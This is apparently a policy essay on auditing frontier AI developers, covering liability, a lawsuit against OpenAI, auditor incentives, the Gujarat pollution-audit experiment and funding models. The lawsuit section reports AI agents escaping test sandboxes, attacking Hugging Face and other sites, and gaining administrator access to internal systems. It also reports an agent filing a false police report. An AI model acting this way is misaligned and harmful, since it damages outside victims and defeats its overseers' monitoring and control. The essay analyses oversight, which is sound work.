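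Private citizens can't sue under the Illinois act, but people harmed by a model can bring ordinary negligence claims. A company's broken promise could help them show that it knew a precaution was needed. State attorneys general also rely on older laws. At least eight states had sued OpenAI over harm from ChatGPT before California's November suit, according to the Associated Press. PPC Land (2026) reported that Florida's case, filed in June, has ten counts and seeks up to $10,000 per violation. The Florida Attorney General's Office also wants to hold Sam Altman personally liable. A personal judgment might influence a chief executive more than a fine the company pays.

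Liability is limited as a deterrent to catastrophic risk because a company can't pay more than it owns. Steven Shavell called this the judgment-proof problem in a 1986 article of that name. If a model contributed to an epidemic that cost $2 trillion, its developer would go bankrupt after paying a small part of the damages. The owners would lose no more money than in a disaster that just exhausted the company's assets, so they have too little reason to prevent the larger one.

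A company that sells shares to the public must also describe material risks to investors, who can sue if its prospectus contains a materially false statement or leaves out something important. If Heron were worth $500 billion, a 1% fall in its share price after a bad audit report would cost its owners $5 billion, or 5,000 times the maximum fine for one violation of SB 53. However, investors might welcome news that a company had released a profitable model a month early, unless they expected lawsuits or a ban to follow.

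### California's case against OpenAI

California Attorney General Rob Bonta sued the OpenAI Foundation and its business arm, OpenAI Group PBC, in San Francisco Superior Court on November 16, 2026, in a case that tests several of these pressures together. His office's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* centres on the July attack on Hugging Face. According to the complaint, OpenAI tested models it knew to be dangerous in a flawed environment, removed safeguards that it uses in its public products, and ignored or missed signs in the preceding weeks that agents had already escaped. OpenAI learned of the attack days later from Hugging Face.

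The complaint also describes attacks on other databases and websites, and an attack in which agents gained administrator-level access to critical OpenAI systems. OpenAI told the attorney general's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. Bonta has called the Hugging Face attack "only one of 80 known incidents", but IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* points out that the 80 incidents are cases OpenAI reported itself, not confirmed cyberattacks.

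One of the state's two claims is under the Unfair Competition Law, which bans unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. The state alleges that OpenAI made misleading statements about how safely it tested models and that it allowed its agents to enter other people's systems without authorization.

The other claim is public nuisance, which in California means an interference that affects a whole community or a considerable number of people. According to IBTimes UK, the state argues that unsafe testing could harm companies, public bodies and people online more than it benefits society.

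Bonta wants the court to do the following:

- order OpenAI to change its practices, which according to Engadget's *California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident* (2026) would include adding monitoring systems and securing its test environments
- order it to abate, or remove, the public nuisance
- make it return money acquired through unfair competition and give up profits from the alleged misconduct
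- impose civil penalties of $2,500 on each defendant for each violation

The total penalty depends on how the court counts violations. With two defendants, each violation could cost up to $5,000. If each reported loss of control were one violation, 80 of them would cost up to $400,000. Headwaters Wire's *California sues OpenAI, alleging its AI agents escaped testing and attacked websites* (2026) notes that the complaint attributes about 17,600 attacker actions to the agents in the Hugging Face attack. If each action were a violation, the total would be up to $88 million. The court could also count misleading statements, or the customers who received them, as in the Johnson & Johnson case.

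Even the higher of these totals would be under half a percent of $20 billion, so the court order is probably the larger threat. OpenAI paused training of its most capable models on September 25 and ended the pause on October 1, according to Headwaters Wire's account of the complaint. OpenAI could decide for itself when to resume, which an injunction would prevent. Other states had asked for a halt before California sued. *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*, from the Pennsylvania Attorney General's Office, describes a joint demand that OpenAI stop the kind of testing that led to the breach until it could show that such testing was safe.

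OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, replied that the suit "appears to single out OpenAI", and that the company had strengthened its safeguards and would keep working with the attorney general. KPBS's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026) notes that Anthropic and Meta have also found that their AI systems hacked into places they shouldn't have. That may be a good reason not to treat OpenAI as uniquely reckless, but a company usually can't defend an unsafe practice by showing that its competitors do the same.

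In November, four advocacy groups, including Public Citizen, filed a separate suit against Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX in the same court under the same competition law. The Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) alleges, for example, that an AI agent submitted a false report to the Philadelphia police. The groups ask only for an injunction, since private plaintiffs can't collect civil penalties under this law. They will have to show that they lost money or property. California's Supreme Court made this easier for organizations in 2023, when it held that the staff time a medical association spent responding to an insurer's policy could count as a loss.

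### SB 53 in the background

The caption of the state's complaint cites the Unfair Competition Law and the nuisance statute, but not SB 53. According to Headwaters Wire, the state alleges that OpenAI failed to implement the continuous, robust monitoring that its own Preparedness Framework calls for. SB 53 requires a large developer to follow its framework, so this allegation closely resembles an SB 53 violation. The state could still bring SB 53 into the case, because the Unfair Competition Law's ban on "unlawful" practices lets a plaintiff rely on violations of other laws.

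Bonta had practical reasons to lead with the older laws. SB 53 provides for fines, while the Unfair Competition Law also lets a judge order a company to change its practices and return money. SB 53's ban on false statements is also narrower, and it exempts reasonable statements made in good faith. Under the competition law, the state only has to show that a statement was likely to deceive the public, not that OpenAI intended to deceive anyone or that a particular customer relied on the statement.

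This makes OpenAI's public statements central to the case. According to the complaint, the company assured people that it tested experimental models under strict control and constant oversight, with robust monitoring and sandboxes strong enough to contain them. The state calls these assurances misleading.

OpenAI's later candour also helped the state. KPBS reported that the case draws on the company's disclosures, and that after the attack OpenAI admitted it had not monitored its agents in ways its researchers considered important. A lawyer at another lab might advise that publishing less is safer. Disclosure rules are useful here because they limit how far a company can follow that advice.

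The state has struggled to get more than the company chose to publish. Bonta's office served an investigative subpoena on September 30. The complaint, as quoted by Johnson (2026) in *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree*, describes the response as "just a smattering of publicly available information", blog posts, and redacted copies of a few dozen external communications. OpenAI says it has engaged constructively. Disputes over what a subpoena requires go to a judge and can take months to settle. An auditor who had been reading the logs since the spring could have given the state a much better starting point.

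An attorney general also needs people who can understand the records. *California Continues to Lead on AI with New Legislation and Enforcement Steps* (Cease, Weaver and colleagues, 2025) reported that California Attorney General Bonta planned to hire an AI expert and "investigative technologists" to help enforce the state's new AI laws. A few such hires could make violations more likely to be detected at many companies, because the same people can work on many cases.

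The outcome of the nuisance claim is hard to predict. In 2017 a California appeals court upheld a finding that three companies had created a public nuisance by promoting lead paint for home use while knowing it was dangerous. They settled in 2019 for $305 million, which shows how expensive abatement can be. But in 2021 Oklahoma's Supreme Court overturned a $465 million opioid judgment against Johnson & Johnson, holding that the state's nuisance law did not cover the marketing and sale of a lawful product. California's case against OpenAI may be stronger in one respect, because the alleged harm came from tests OpenAI itself ran rather than from customers' use of a product. However, the best-documented attack had one main victim, and the state will have to connect it to a danger to the wider public.

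### European and federal enforcement

The European Commission gained the power to fine providers of general-purpose models on August 2, 2026, a year after the providers' duties began. Providers of models that were on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. The Commission's AI Office can demand documents and test a model itself or through independent experts. With the backing of the courts, it can also examine whether a model's risks are acceptable, not only whether the company described them honestly. American states can't easily do this. A business that builds products on a model can file a complaint about its provider, and a panel of independent scientists can alert the AI Office to a dangerous model.

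A first fine could still be years away. The Commission must send the company its preliminary findings and hear its reply before deciding, and the company can then appeal to the EU's courts. Under the Digital Services Act, a separate EU law for online platforms, the Commission opened proceedings against X in December 2023 and imposed its first fine, €120 million, two years later. The Commission can also fine a provider that supplies incorrect information or refuses access to a model, so its position is stronger than Bonta's has been in his dispute over the subpoena.

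In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces a general ban on unfair and deceptive business practices. On September 30, 2026, an FTC official confirmed to Reuters that the agency was investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI companies. An investigation is not an accusation and may end without a case.

The FTC usually can't fine a company for a first deceptive statement. Instead, it obtains an order prohibiting the conduct, and can seek penalties of more than $50,000 per violation if the company breaks the order. These orders often last 20 years and may require regular outside assessments. An FTC settlement could therefore require an AI developer to undergo audits before Congress passes a law that does.

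### An audit law that few employers followed

New York City already requires one kind of AI audit. Under Local Law 144, enforced since July 2023, employers that use certain automated tools to screen job candidates must have an independent auditor check the tools for bias every year. They must also post a summary of the results and tell candidates that they use the tools. The fine is up to $500 for a first violation and up to $1,500 for later ones.

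In *Null Compliance* (2024), Lucas Wright and colleagues examined how employers responded. They had 155 student investigators search the websites of 391 employers, as a job applicant might. The students found audit reports from only 18 employers, less than 5%, and notices to candidates from 13.

The other 373 employers did not necessarily break the law. Some may have used no automated tools, and the law covers only tools that substantially assist or replace human judgement. Each employer decides whether its own tool does. An outsider who finds no report can't tell whether the employer is exempt or ignoring the law, which is why Wright and colleagues call the result "null compliance".

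The size of the fines mattered less than the chance of getting caught. Each day of use counts as a separate violation, so an employer that used an unaudited tool every day for a year could owe about $546,500, probably far more than an audit would cost. But if the employer had a 1 in 1,000 chance of getting caught, its expected fine would be about $550. Publishing an audit could also help rejected candidates sue for discrimination, which made compliance more expensive.

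In December 2025, the New York State Comptroller, who audits public agencies, published a review of the city's enforcement. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection relied mostly on complaints but received only two between July 2023 and June 2025. Candidates seldom know that software rejected them, so they seldom know they have reason to complain. Those who wanted to complain might not have reached the right office, because the city's 311 helpline misdirected three-quarters of the comptroller's test calls about the issue.

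The department had also checked 32 companies itself and found one case of non-compliance. The comptroller's staff examined the same companies under the same law and found at least 17 potential violations, so most of the difference came from how thoroughly each team looked.

Illinois should find it easier to notice a missing audit because its law covers only a few very large companies, and its thresholds for computing power and revenue leave a developer less room to decide that it is exempt. The attorney general could list the companies and check in 2029 which of them had sent a report. Judging the quality of a report will take the kind of work that the comptroller's staff did and the city's department did not.

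## Who pays the auditor

In an auditee-pays arrangement, the audited company chooses and pays the auditor. Most audits in other industries already work this way, and Illinois's audits of frontier developers will from 2028. Because a developer can hire a different auditor the next year, its auditor is less free to report violations than the comptroller's staff, who could report 17 potential violations in New York without losing any business.

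### When an honest report costs money

Suppose Kestrel, an imaginary audit firm, discovers that Heron released a model without a test it had promised. Kestrel can report this or leave it out. If it cares only about money, it will report honestly when

q × D > a × V

Here q is the chance that someone later exposes a false report, and D is what exposure would cost Kestrel in fines, lawsuits and lost clients. V is the future profit Kestrel expects from Heron, and a is the chance that an honest report would make Heron take its business elsewhere.

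Say Kestrel makes a profit of $400,000 a year on Heron's audit and expects to keep the job for another five years, so V is $2 million. There is a 75% chance that Heron would drop Kestrel after a bad report. Exposure would cost Kestrel $10 million, but the chance of it is only 5%.

| Arrangement | Expected cost of an honest report | Expected cost of a false one | Which pays better? |
|---|---|---|---|
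| Heron chooses and pays | $1.5 million | $500,000 | False report |
| Same, but repeat checks raise the chance of exposure to 20% | $1.5 million | $2 million | Honest report |
| Repeat checks, but Heron also buys advice from Kestrel at a profit of $2 million a year | $9 million | $2 million | False report |
| An outside body assigns Kestrel and sets its fee; no repeat checks or advice | Nothing | $500,000 | Honest report |

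Larger penalties would also help, but their effect is limited because a firm can't pay more than it is worth (the judgment-proof problem). If Kestrel is a new firm worth $3 million, a 5% chance of losing everything is an expected loss of only $150,000.

Few auditors make this calculation so deliberately. Max Bazerman and two colleagues argued in a 1997 article, *The Impossibility of Auditor Independence*, that people deeply involved in a client's interests can't stay impartial even if they try. An auditor might honestly come to believe that a missing test was minor.

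Heron can also shop around for a lenient auditor. If eight firms could do the audit, and each has a 10% chance of being lenient enough to overlook the missing test, there is a 57% chance that at least one of them would, and Heron only has to find that one. Over time, the lenient firm will win more clients than the strict ones.

### The Gujarat experiment

The best test of a remedy is a two-year experiment that Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues ran with the pollution regulator in Gujarat, an industrial state in western India. They describe it in *Truth-telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013).

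Since 1996, a court order had required plants with high pollution potential to submit a yearly audit. The plants hired and paid the auditors, who visited three times a year, measured pollutants in the air and water, and sent the results to the plant and the regulator. Auditors needed a new certificate every two years, could not audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and could lose their certificate for false reports. But plants reported paying about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) on average, while a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common type, cost around 40,000. Many auditors were evidently not taking all the readings they reported.

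The experiment covered 473 plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat in 2009 and 2010. The researchers randomly selected about half of them for a new system with four parts:

- The researchers assigned an auditor at random, and the plant had to use it.
- A central pool, for which the researchers had raised the money, paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees. This covered the average cost of the work and left a small profit.
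- Engineering colleges repeated 20% of the auditors' readings, typically about ten days later and without warning.
- In the second year, auditors earned more for accuracy. The most accurate half received 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

Near the end of the second year, the colleges also took readings at plants under the old system, so the researchers could compare the auditors' reports with independent measurements in both groups.

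| | Old system | New system |
|---|---|---|
| Readings for airborne particles that auditors put just below the limit | 73% | 39% |
| Readings that the colleges found there | 19% | 14% |
| Gap between reported and measured compliance, all pollutants | 29 percentage points | About 5 percentage points |

"Just below" means between 75% and 100% of the legal limit. Under the old system, auditors reported that 93% of plants met the limit for particles, but the colleges found that 59% exceeded it. The new system reduced false reports of compliance by about 80%.

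Fifteen audit firms worked under both systems in the second year, and they reported more pollution at the plants assigned to them than at the plants that had hired them. So better auditors choosing the better-paid work can't explain the change.

About six months after the last audits, plants under the new system polluted less than plants under the old one, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations (a measure of how widely readings vary). Nearly all of the reduction was in water pollution, and it came from the dirtiest plants. The share of readings within the legal limits rose only from 57% to 60%, which could be due to chance. The 0.21 figure also depends partly on a few very dirty plants under the old system. When the researchers capped the most extreme readings, the reduction fell to between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations.

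The worst plants responded most to more honest audits because they were the most likely to face severe penalties. The regulator threatened to close plants or cut off their power in more than 70% of cases where an inspector found pollution above ten times the limit, but in fewer than 10% of cases where it was less than one and a half times the limit. Duflo and colleagues tentatively estimated that the new system cost $1,300 per plant and brought benefits of $7,300, mostly from cleaner water and air.

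The researchers tested the four parts as a package, so the experiment can't show how well random assignment or central payment would work alone. There is some evidence on the other two parts, but it is weaker than the main result because the comparisons were not randomized. Reported pollution jumped at the start of the second year, just when the accuracy bonus began, which suggests that the bonus helped. Auditors also reported more accurately at plants under the old system if the colleges had recently checked their work there.

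The parts also probably depend on each other. An auditor whose work wasn't checked could keep a higher fee without doing a better audit. Without random assignment, auditors would still benefit from a reputation for leniency, even if their work were checked. Gujarat's regulator was convinced enough to issue guidelines in 2015 that require random assignment, according to *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, a page from J-PAL, the research network to which the four economists belong.

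### From smokestacks to AI models

An audit of a frontier developer differs from one of a textile plant in several ways that could weaken the effect.

A second team can check a chimney emissions reading by repeating the measurement with the same instrument, and it could recheck a compliance audit in much the same way. But honest reviewers who judge adequacy can disagree, so a bonus for accuracy would reward them for agreeing with whoever checks their work.

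Gujarat had 42 audit firms in the first year of the experiment, all doing standard work. Frontier AI has a handful of auditors with different specialities, so assigning them at random might send biologists to audit a company's computer security. Learning how a developer works also takes time. Duflo and colleagues suggest assignments of more than a year in complex industries, but this would give auditors more time to grow friendly with the client.

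A small factory could not offer its auditor much, but Heron could offer a job worth several years of an auditor's salary, or a research contract after the audit ends. The auditor might have these in mind without ever asking for them. Random assignment would not remove this temptation, so it would have to be combined with rules on auditors' later work for the companies they audit.

The penalties differ too. In the year before the experiment, the regulator cut off utilities at about one in ten of the plants in the study. A developer facing a $1 million fine might ignore a report that a dye factory at risk of losing its utilities would have taken seriously. The experiment also ran for only two years, and Duflo and colleagues warn that the effect could fade if the people doing the repeat checks began colluding with the auditors.

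The main finding about incentives still seems likely to apply to AI. The same audit firms behaved differently when the plant could no longer choose them and someone checked their work, and there is no obvious reason software auditors would respond differently.

### Bonds, accounts and platforms

In *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025), Apollo Research supports an evaluation field that models itself on larger, well-established industries. The field has reason to be selective about what it copies, because in every audit market that Duflo and colleagues knew of, the audited party hired the auditor directly.

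Credit ratings are the best-known failure. Before 2008, banks bundled thousands of home loans into bonds and paid agencies such as Moody's and Standard & Poor's to rate them. If an analyst thought a bond did not deserve the top rating, the bank could take it to a more compliant agency, as Scholl points out in *Don’t let independent AI audits provide a false sense of safety*. A US government commission later found that 83% of the mortgage securities that Moody's gave its top rating in 2006 were downgraded.

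The agencies also relied on models that underestimated how far house prices could fall, so bad ratings alone don't prove that money caused the problem. Günter Strobl and Han Xia's study of company ratings, cited by Duflo and colleagues, gives more direct evidence. It compared an agency paid by the companies it rated with one paid by investors. The two agencies' ratings of the same companies differed more when the first agency had more business at stake.

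Standard & Poor's paid $1.375 billion in 2015 to settle claims over its ratings, and Moody's paid $864 million in 2017. Both agencies survived, and the settlements came about a decade after they had collected the fees for those ratings. In 2010 the US Senate voted for a board that would assign agencies to certain bonds. The final law replaced the board with a study, and banks still choose which agencies rate the bonds.

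Congress went further with financial auditors after the energy company Enron collapsed in 2001. In 2000, Enron had paid its auditor, Arthur Andersen, $25 million for auditing and $27 million for other work. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 banned auditors from selling many other services to the companies they audit. It moved the choice of auditor from managers to a committee of independent directors and created a board that inspects auditors' work and can fine them. Companies still pay their auditors, but they also fund the board through a compulsory fee. Three former heads of the Securities and Exchange Commission wanted companies to change audit firms regularly, but Congress did not require it.

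In terms of the formula, the reforms reduced V and raised q. In 2023, inspectors still concluded that auditors had not gathered enough evidence in 46% of the audits they inspected. Inspectors deliberately choose riskier audits, and a weak audit can still reach the right answer, so this does not mean that almost half of company accounts were false. But it suggests that a lot of poor work would go unnoticed without inspections.

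Andersen lost its clients after Enron, which should have taught other firms to be careful. But according to Scholl, governments have since avoided destroying another large accounting firm because so few are left. He notes that the accountants of FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange that collapsed in 2022, faced a fine of just $745,000. AI auditing could have this problem from the start. If only two firms can audit a frontier developer, a regulator that bans one gives the other a monopoly. Duflo and colleagues see a benefit in concentrated markets, because a well-known firm has more to lose from a scandal, but they add that recent American experience shows this isn't enough.

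The EU's Digital Services Act requires platforms with more than 45 million monthly users in the EU to commission and pay for an independent audit every year. The auditor can't sell the platform other services related to the audit in the 12 months before or after it, audit the same platform for more than ten years in a row, or accept a fee that depends on the result. If the opinion isn't fully positive, the platform has a month to explain how it will follow the auditor's recommendations or why it won't. These rules limit side payments, but the platform can still replace a strict auditor after one year.

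### When paid auditors report bad news

A company that pays its auditor does not always get a clean report. The first audits under the Digital Services Act, published in late 2024, included negative opinions from firms paid by the platforms. Even in Gujarat's old system, where industrial plants paid their own pollution auditors, the auditors reported about 17% of readings as over the limit.

In 2018 Facebook commissioned a civil rights audit from Laura Murphy, a former official of the American Civil Liberties Union. Her final report in 2020 strongly criticized the company for leaving up posts by President Trump that she thought could suppress voting. Murphy had a reputation to protect outside the technology industry, and her career did not depend on more work from Facebook.

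Wirecard, a German payments company, shows how the length of an auditor's relationship with its client can matter. The accounting firm EY approved Wirecard's accounts for about a decade. In 2019, after newspaper reports of fraud, Wirecard's supervisory board hired a different firm, KPMG, for a single investigation. KPMG reported in April 2020 that it could not verify whether much of the company's profit was real. Two months later, EY refused to approve the latest accounts, €1.9 billion turned out to be missing, and Wirecard filed for insolvency. Wirecard was paying KPMG too, but KPMG had no recurring audit fees to protect and knew that journalists would read its report closely.

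A developer's board could do the same by hiring a second firm for a one-off check of its regular auditor. But these cases include only the bad news that paid auditors reported. Nobody can count the reports that auditors softened, so the repeat measurements in Gujarat are more informative than any list of auditors who reported bad news.

### Ways to pay for frontier AI audits

Proposals for frontier AI differ in who chooses the auditor and where the money comes from.

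| Design | Who chooses | Who pays | How a developer could punish a bad report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct payment with conflict rules | Developer | Developer | Hire someone else |
| Levy with independent assignment | Public body | Developers, by law | Lobby to cut the levy |
| Pooled fund | The fund | Developers, voluntarily, and donors | Stop contributing |
| Competing licensed verifiers | Developer, from a list | Developer | Switch to another verifier |
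| Public evaluators | Government | Taxpayers | Refuse access, unless the law requires it |
| Philanthropy | Evaluator and developer agree | Donors | Refuse access |

Illinois chose to have developers pay their auditors directly. The Illinois General Assembly's *Amendment to Senate Bill 315* (2026), filed in May, bars the developer and auditor from having a financial interest in each other, and bars the developer from making any payment depend on the audit's results. The auditor's report must name the people involved and disclose their conflicts of interest. These rules prevent crude bribes, such as a bonus for a clean report, but a developer could still replace its auditor after an honest report, since the amendment doesn't limit dismissals or require anyone to repeat a sample of the work. It also doesn't define "financial interest", so a court might have to decide whether a large consulting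 contract counts.

California's AB 1405 has broader rules on conflicts. It bars an auditor from an audit if any financial, business, employment or other interest would reasonably be expected to impair its objectivity, according to Mondaq. Auditors can't evaluate their own earlier work, or assign anyone to an audit who, within the past 12 months, had material responsibility at the company for the subject of the audit. A CalMatters digest of the bill before its final passage also lists a ban on seeking a job with the audited company during the audit, which would still allow an auditor to accept one after the audit ends.

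Rules borrowed from accounting may be hard to apply to such a small industry. International ethics standards for accountants require extra safeguards when one publicly important client supplies more than 15% of a firm's fees for two years running. If an AI auditor had five clients paying equal fees, each would supply 20%. The auditor would need at least seven such clients to stay below 15%, and there may not be seven frontier developers willing to hire it.

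California has given developers another reason to want a clean audit. Under SB 813, an audit is "relevant to, but not conclusive of," a lawsuit over harm caused by a model. This could reward careful companies, but it also makes a favourable report more useful to careless ones. Organizations that earn the state's credential will at least have to report each year the funding sources relevant to their independence.

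A levy on developers, with auditors assigned independently, would be closest to what worked in Gujarat. A 0.02% levy on combined developer revenue of $50 billion would raise $10 million a year, enough for five audits at $2 million each. Neither part of the idea is new. The expert panel that Newsom convened has raised the possibility of officials assigning auditors, and New York makes large developers share the cost of its new regulator.

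Assigning auditors would remove their reward for leniency, but they could still profit by doing less work. If Kestrel gets a fixed $1 million, and a thorough audit costs $800,000 while a superficial one costs $300,000, it makes an extra $500,000 from the superficial audit. A public body would therefore need to repeat some of the work, as the engineering colleges did. That body could also favour auditors whose politics it liked, which is one of Brundage and colleagues' concerns about government control. Published criteria and a random draw among qualified firms would reduce that risk.

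A pooled fund could start without a new law. In *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI*, Koivula and Tlaie (2025) propose that each leading company contribute 0.05% of its capital spending on general-purpose AI. They estimate this at about $10 million to $50 million per company at 2025 spending levels, in the same range as the audit fees of large American companies. An independent non-profit would run the fund, which would choose and pay the assessors, rotate them after a set period, and give them a protected channel for reporting interference. Jefferson Public Radio reported that Caroline Siegel-Singh of the Federation of American Scientists, a think tank, wants companies and governments to pool the money, and that Anthropic has endorsed the idea of pooled payment.

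Under this plan, one unhappy developer could not easily punish an assessor, because the others would keep paying, but the developers together could do so by contributing less after a year of harsh reports. Koivula and Tlaie want the Frontier Model Forum, the large developers' industry body, to provide the initial money, so the fund's independence would depend heavily on its charter. *Toward a Better Evaluations Ecosystem*, a post on the LessWrong forum, suggests some useful limits. Auditors would be non-profits funded by companies, governments and outside donors, no funder would be essential to an auditor's survival, and the companies would have no board seats.

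### Can verifiers compete on quality?

Fathom, a non-profit that works on AI governance, prefers a market in which the government would set the safety outcomes it wants and license several independent verification organizations. Developers that chose to join would get some protection from lawsuits. A verifier that failed to ensure those outcomes could lose its licence. Gillian Hadfield of Johns Hopkins University and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, described a similar system in 2023, in which the private verifiers could also penalize developers. Supporters hope competition would push verifiers to develop better tests.

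Scholl thinks the verifiers would compete to be fast and cheap rather than to produce better tests. A developer has little reason to pay for scrutiny beyond the minimum, and its customers may not want it either. Someone who buys a building wants strict inspectors because they don't want it to burn down, but a business buying an AI model may see a strict verifier as a source of delay, since most of the harm from a catastrophe would fall on other people. Assigning verifiers at random would stop developers from shopping around, but Scholl argues that it would also eliminate the competition that was supposed to improve the tests.

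The threat of losing a licence may do little to deter lenient reports. Suppose a verifier's licence is worth $50 million and each lenient report carries a 1 in 500 chance of a disaster that would make the verifier lose its licence. The expected loss is $100,000, which could easily be less than the profit from one client. The threat works better if officials can withdraw a licence for poor work they discover before anything goes wrong.

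Officials could get around Scholl's dilemma, at least for compliance audits, by assigning the work themselves and giving more of it to verifiers whose findings held up best in repeat checks. The verifiers would still compete, but to impress the regulator instead of the developer. Gujarat's accuracy bonus was a simple version of this. It would be harder to do for adequacy reviews, because officials might have to wait years to learn whose judgement was better, if they ever learned.

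Public evaluators such as the UK AI Security Institute do not depend on fees from the developers they test. But governments set their budgets, and a minister who wants to attract AI investment may not welcome an alarming report about a company planning a new data centre. Evaluators also need the developer's permission to test a model where the law gives them no right to do so.

### How independent is METR?

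METR also avoids fees. It says on its website that it is funded mainly by donations and has not accepted funding from AI companies. It won't accept donations made by employees of frontier AI companies or at their direction, and it promises to disclose in its assessments any conflicts that it could not mitigate. This payment policy is stricter than any of the laws above would require.

The companies still provide resources that METR needs. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon have given it access to their models and free tokens (free use of the models), which METR describes as significant. METR uses these for its own research and engineering as well as for evaluations, so a company unhappy with an assessment could disrupt much more than that assessment by withdrawing them.

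Donors can have interests too. METR's supporters include donors who follow the recommendations of the Survival and Flourishing Fund. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype and the fund's largest source of money, also led Anthropic's first large investment round in 2021. He has publicly called for AI development to slow down, so it is unclear which way any influence he might have would push.

People also move between evaluators and developers. METR's founder, Beth Barnes, explained in *ElizabethBarnes's quick takes* that METR competes directly with frontier developers for staff because it needs people who understand the latest safety research. Those developers are therefore the most likely next employers of METR's researchers. Barnes once worked at OpenAI and received equity in it. She has written that she would have sold it sooner if OpenAI had offered more chances to sell, and that OpenAI did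 not let her give it away. In 2021 she made a legally binding pledge to donate 80% of it. This greatly reduced her personal stake, but someone in her position would still keep a fifth of any gain and might care how much the charities received.

METR grew out of the Alignment Research Center, a non-profit whose founder, Paul Christiano, had led a research team at OpenAI. From 2023 to 2024 he was also one of the first trustees of the trust that elects part of Anthropic's board. The evaluators are also closely connected to each other. Ryan Greenblatt, who represented Redwood Research in the Hugging Face investigation, was on METR's staff list by late November 2026. A report from two organizations may therefore offer less of a second opinion than readers assume.

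An auditor's friendships and beliefs are harder to regulate than their shareholdings. People who enter this field often know each other from the same conferences and research programmes, wherever they choose to work. A commenter on *Why AI Evaluation Regimes are bad*, another LessWrong post, thought that many people choose evaluation because it seems cooperative, while advocacy could cause conflict. If so, the profession may attract people who are uncomfortable accusing a company of lying. Excluding everyone with ties to a developer would leave very few people able to do the work, so disclosing those ties and using evaluators from different backgrounds is more realistic.

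None of these ties shows that METR has softened a finding to please a company, and its criticism of Anthropic's public risk report in November is evidence that it hasn't. METR has also been modest about its earlier work, saying in *Clarifying METR's Auditing Role* that nobody should consider it to have "audited" GPT-4 or Claude, because those projects were informal pilots under confidentiality agreements and did not provide meaningful oversight.

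METR's researchers admitted in the Hugging Face report that worries about future access affected their judgement, which is the clearest evidence of pressure on METR. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, the California legislator, told Jefferson Public Radio that she hears the same from other evaluators: "We have to be careful, because we want them to let us back in." In the formula, V is then the value of the next invitation instead of the next fee. Evaluators would still depend on invitations if a pooled fund or a generous donor paid them, but not if developers had a legal duty to admit whichever evaluator a public body assigned.

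## Audit capacity and what its funders could change

A legal duty to admit auditors achieves little if there are too few of them. Auditors also need tested methods, computing power and secure places to read confidential files. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University, told CNBC (2026) that "to a degree, the problem, as always, is money." Donors, investors and governments promised much more money in 2026, though mostly for work other than audits.

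### Who could do the work

METR raised commitments of about $71 million in the six months to August 2026, according to METR's *Updates*. In 2024 it received $13.6 million in contributions and spent $8.2 million, its tax filing in ProPublica's *Model Evaluation And Threat Research* shows. The commitments and the 2024 contributions are not directly comparable, because donors may pay a commitment over several years. METR plans to spend the new money on research into what AI agents can do, as well as on risk assessments and incident investigations. It has fewer than 50 full-time staff, according to CNBC, and six of them now work inside Anthropic.

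Other non-profits also spend much of their money on research. In late 2025, Transluce, which builds AI tools for examining other AI systems, set out to raise $11 million for one year. It planned to put 60% into expanding its research and 15%, about $1.7 million, into evaluating new models and urgent public risks. FAR.AI secured more than $30 million in 2025, but that money was for safety research and building up the field, according to *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026).

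The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), which Miles Brundage co-founded after leaving OpenAI, promotes audits but does not plan to become an audit firm. It works on standards, tools and pilot projects. By January 2026 it had raised $7.5 million of the $13 million it wanted for 14 staff and two years of work (Kahn, 2026, *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute, calls for independent safety audits*).

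Some evaluators have turned to investors. Apollo Research (2026) became a public benefit corporation, a company that can weigh a public mission against profit, and raised a first round of investment without announcing the sum. Apollo Research's *About* page lists about 37 staff. Apollo wants to sell tools for monitoring AI agents, first to companies at the frontier of developing or using them. If those customers include developers that Apollo evaluates, it will have a conflict of interest like Arthur Andersen's with Enron. Apollo has reserved board seats for directors independent of the company and its funders, and philanthropy still pays for part of its research.

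Investors have put larger sums into companies that measure how useful models are. Vals AI, which tests models on industry tasks, raised $40 million in August 2026 and grew from eight employees to about 30 within the year, according to CNBC. LMArena (2026), which collects users' judgements of competing models, raised $150 million and sells evaluations to AI labs and other businesses. Developers have more reason to buy tests that help them improve their products than tests that might delay a release.

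Large consulting firms could add staff quickly. Anthropic is paying Faculty, the specialist AI business of consulting firm Accenture, to test its safeguards, although CNBC reported that Anthropic would prefer pooled or government funding in the long term.

The best-funded public evaluator is the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI). The UK's science and technology department, DSIT (2025), planned to give it £60 million a year until 2030, slightly less than the £66 million for 2025/26. In October 2026 the government promised another £120 million ($161 million), according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UK pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*. If the government spread this over three years, AISI would have about £100 million ($134 million) a year. The budget also included £40 million for a new unit to investigate incidents involving rogue AI agents, according to Professional Security's *Budget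 comments* (2026).

The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation started with far less funding. In 2024, when it was called the US AI Safety Institute, Congress allowed up to $10 million for it. Neither institute has a role in the Illinois audits.

### What the Illinois audits could cost

Nobody knows how many developers the Illinois law will cover in 2028 or how thorough their audits will be, so the estimate below gives a low case and a high case. The cost of each audit is the number of staff-years times the cost of a staff-year, plus the cost of computing power.

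| Assumption | Low case | High case |
|---|---|---|
| Developers covered | 5 | 12 |
| Audit team for each developer | 6 people for 4 months | 10 people all year |
| Staff-years for each developer | 2 | 10 |
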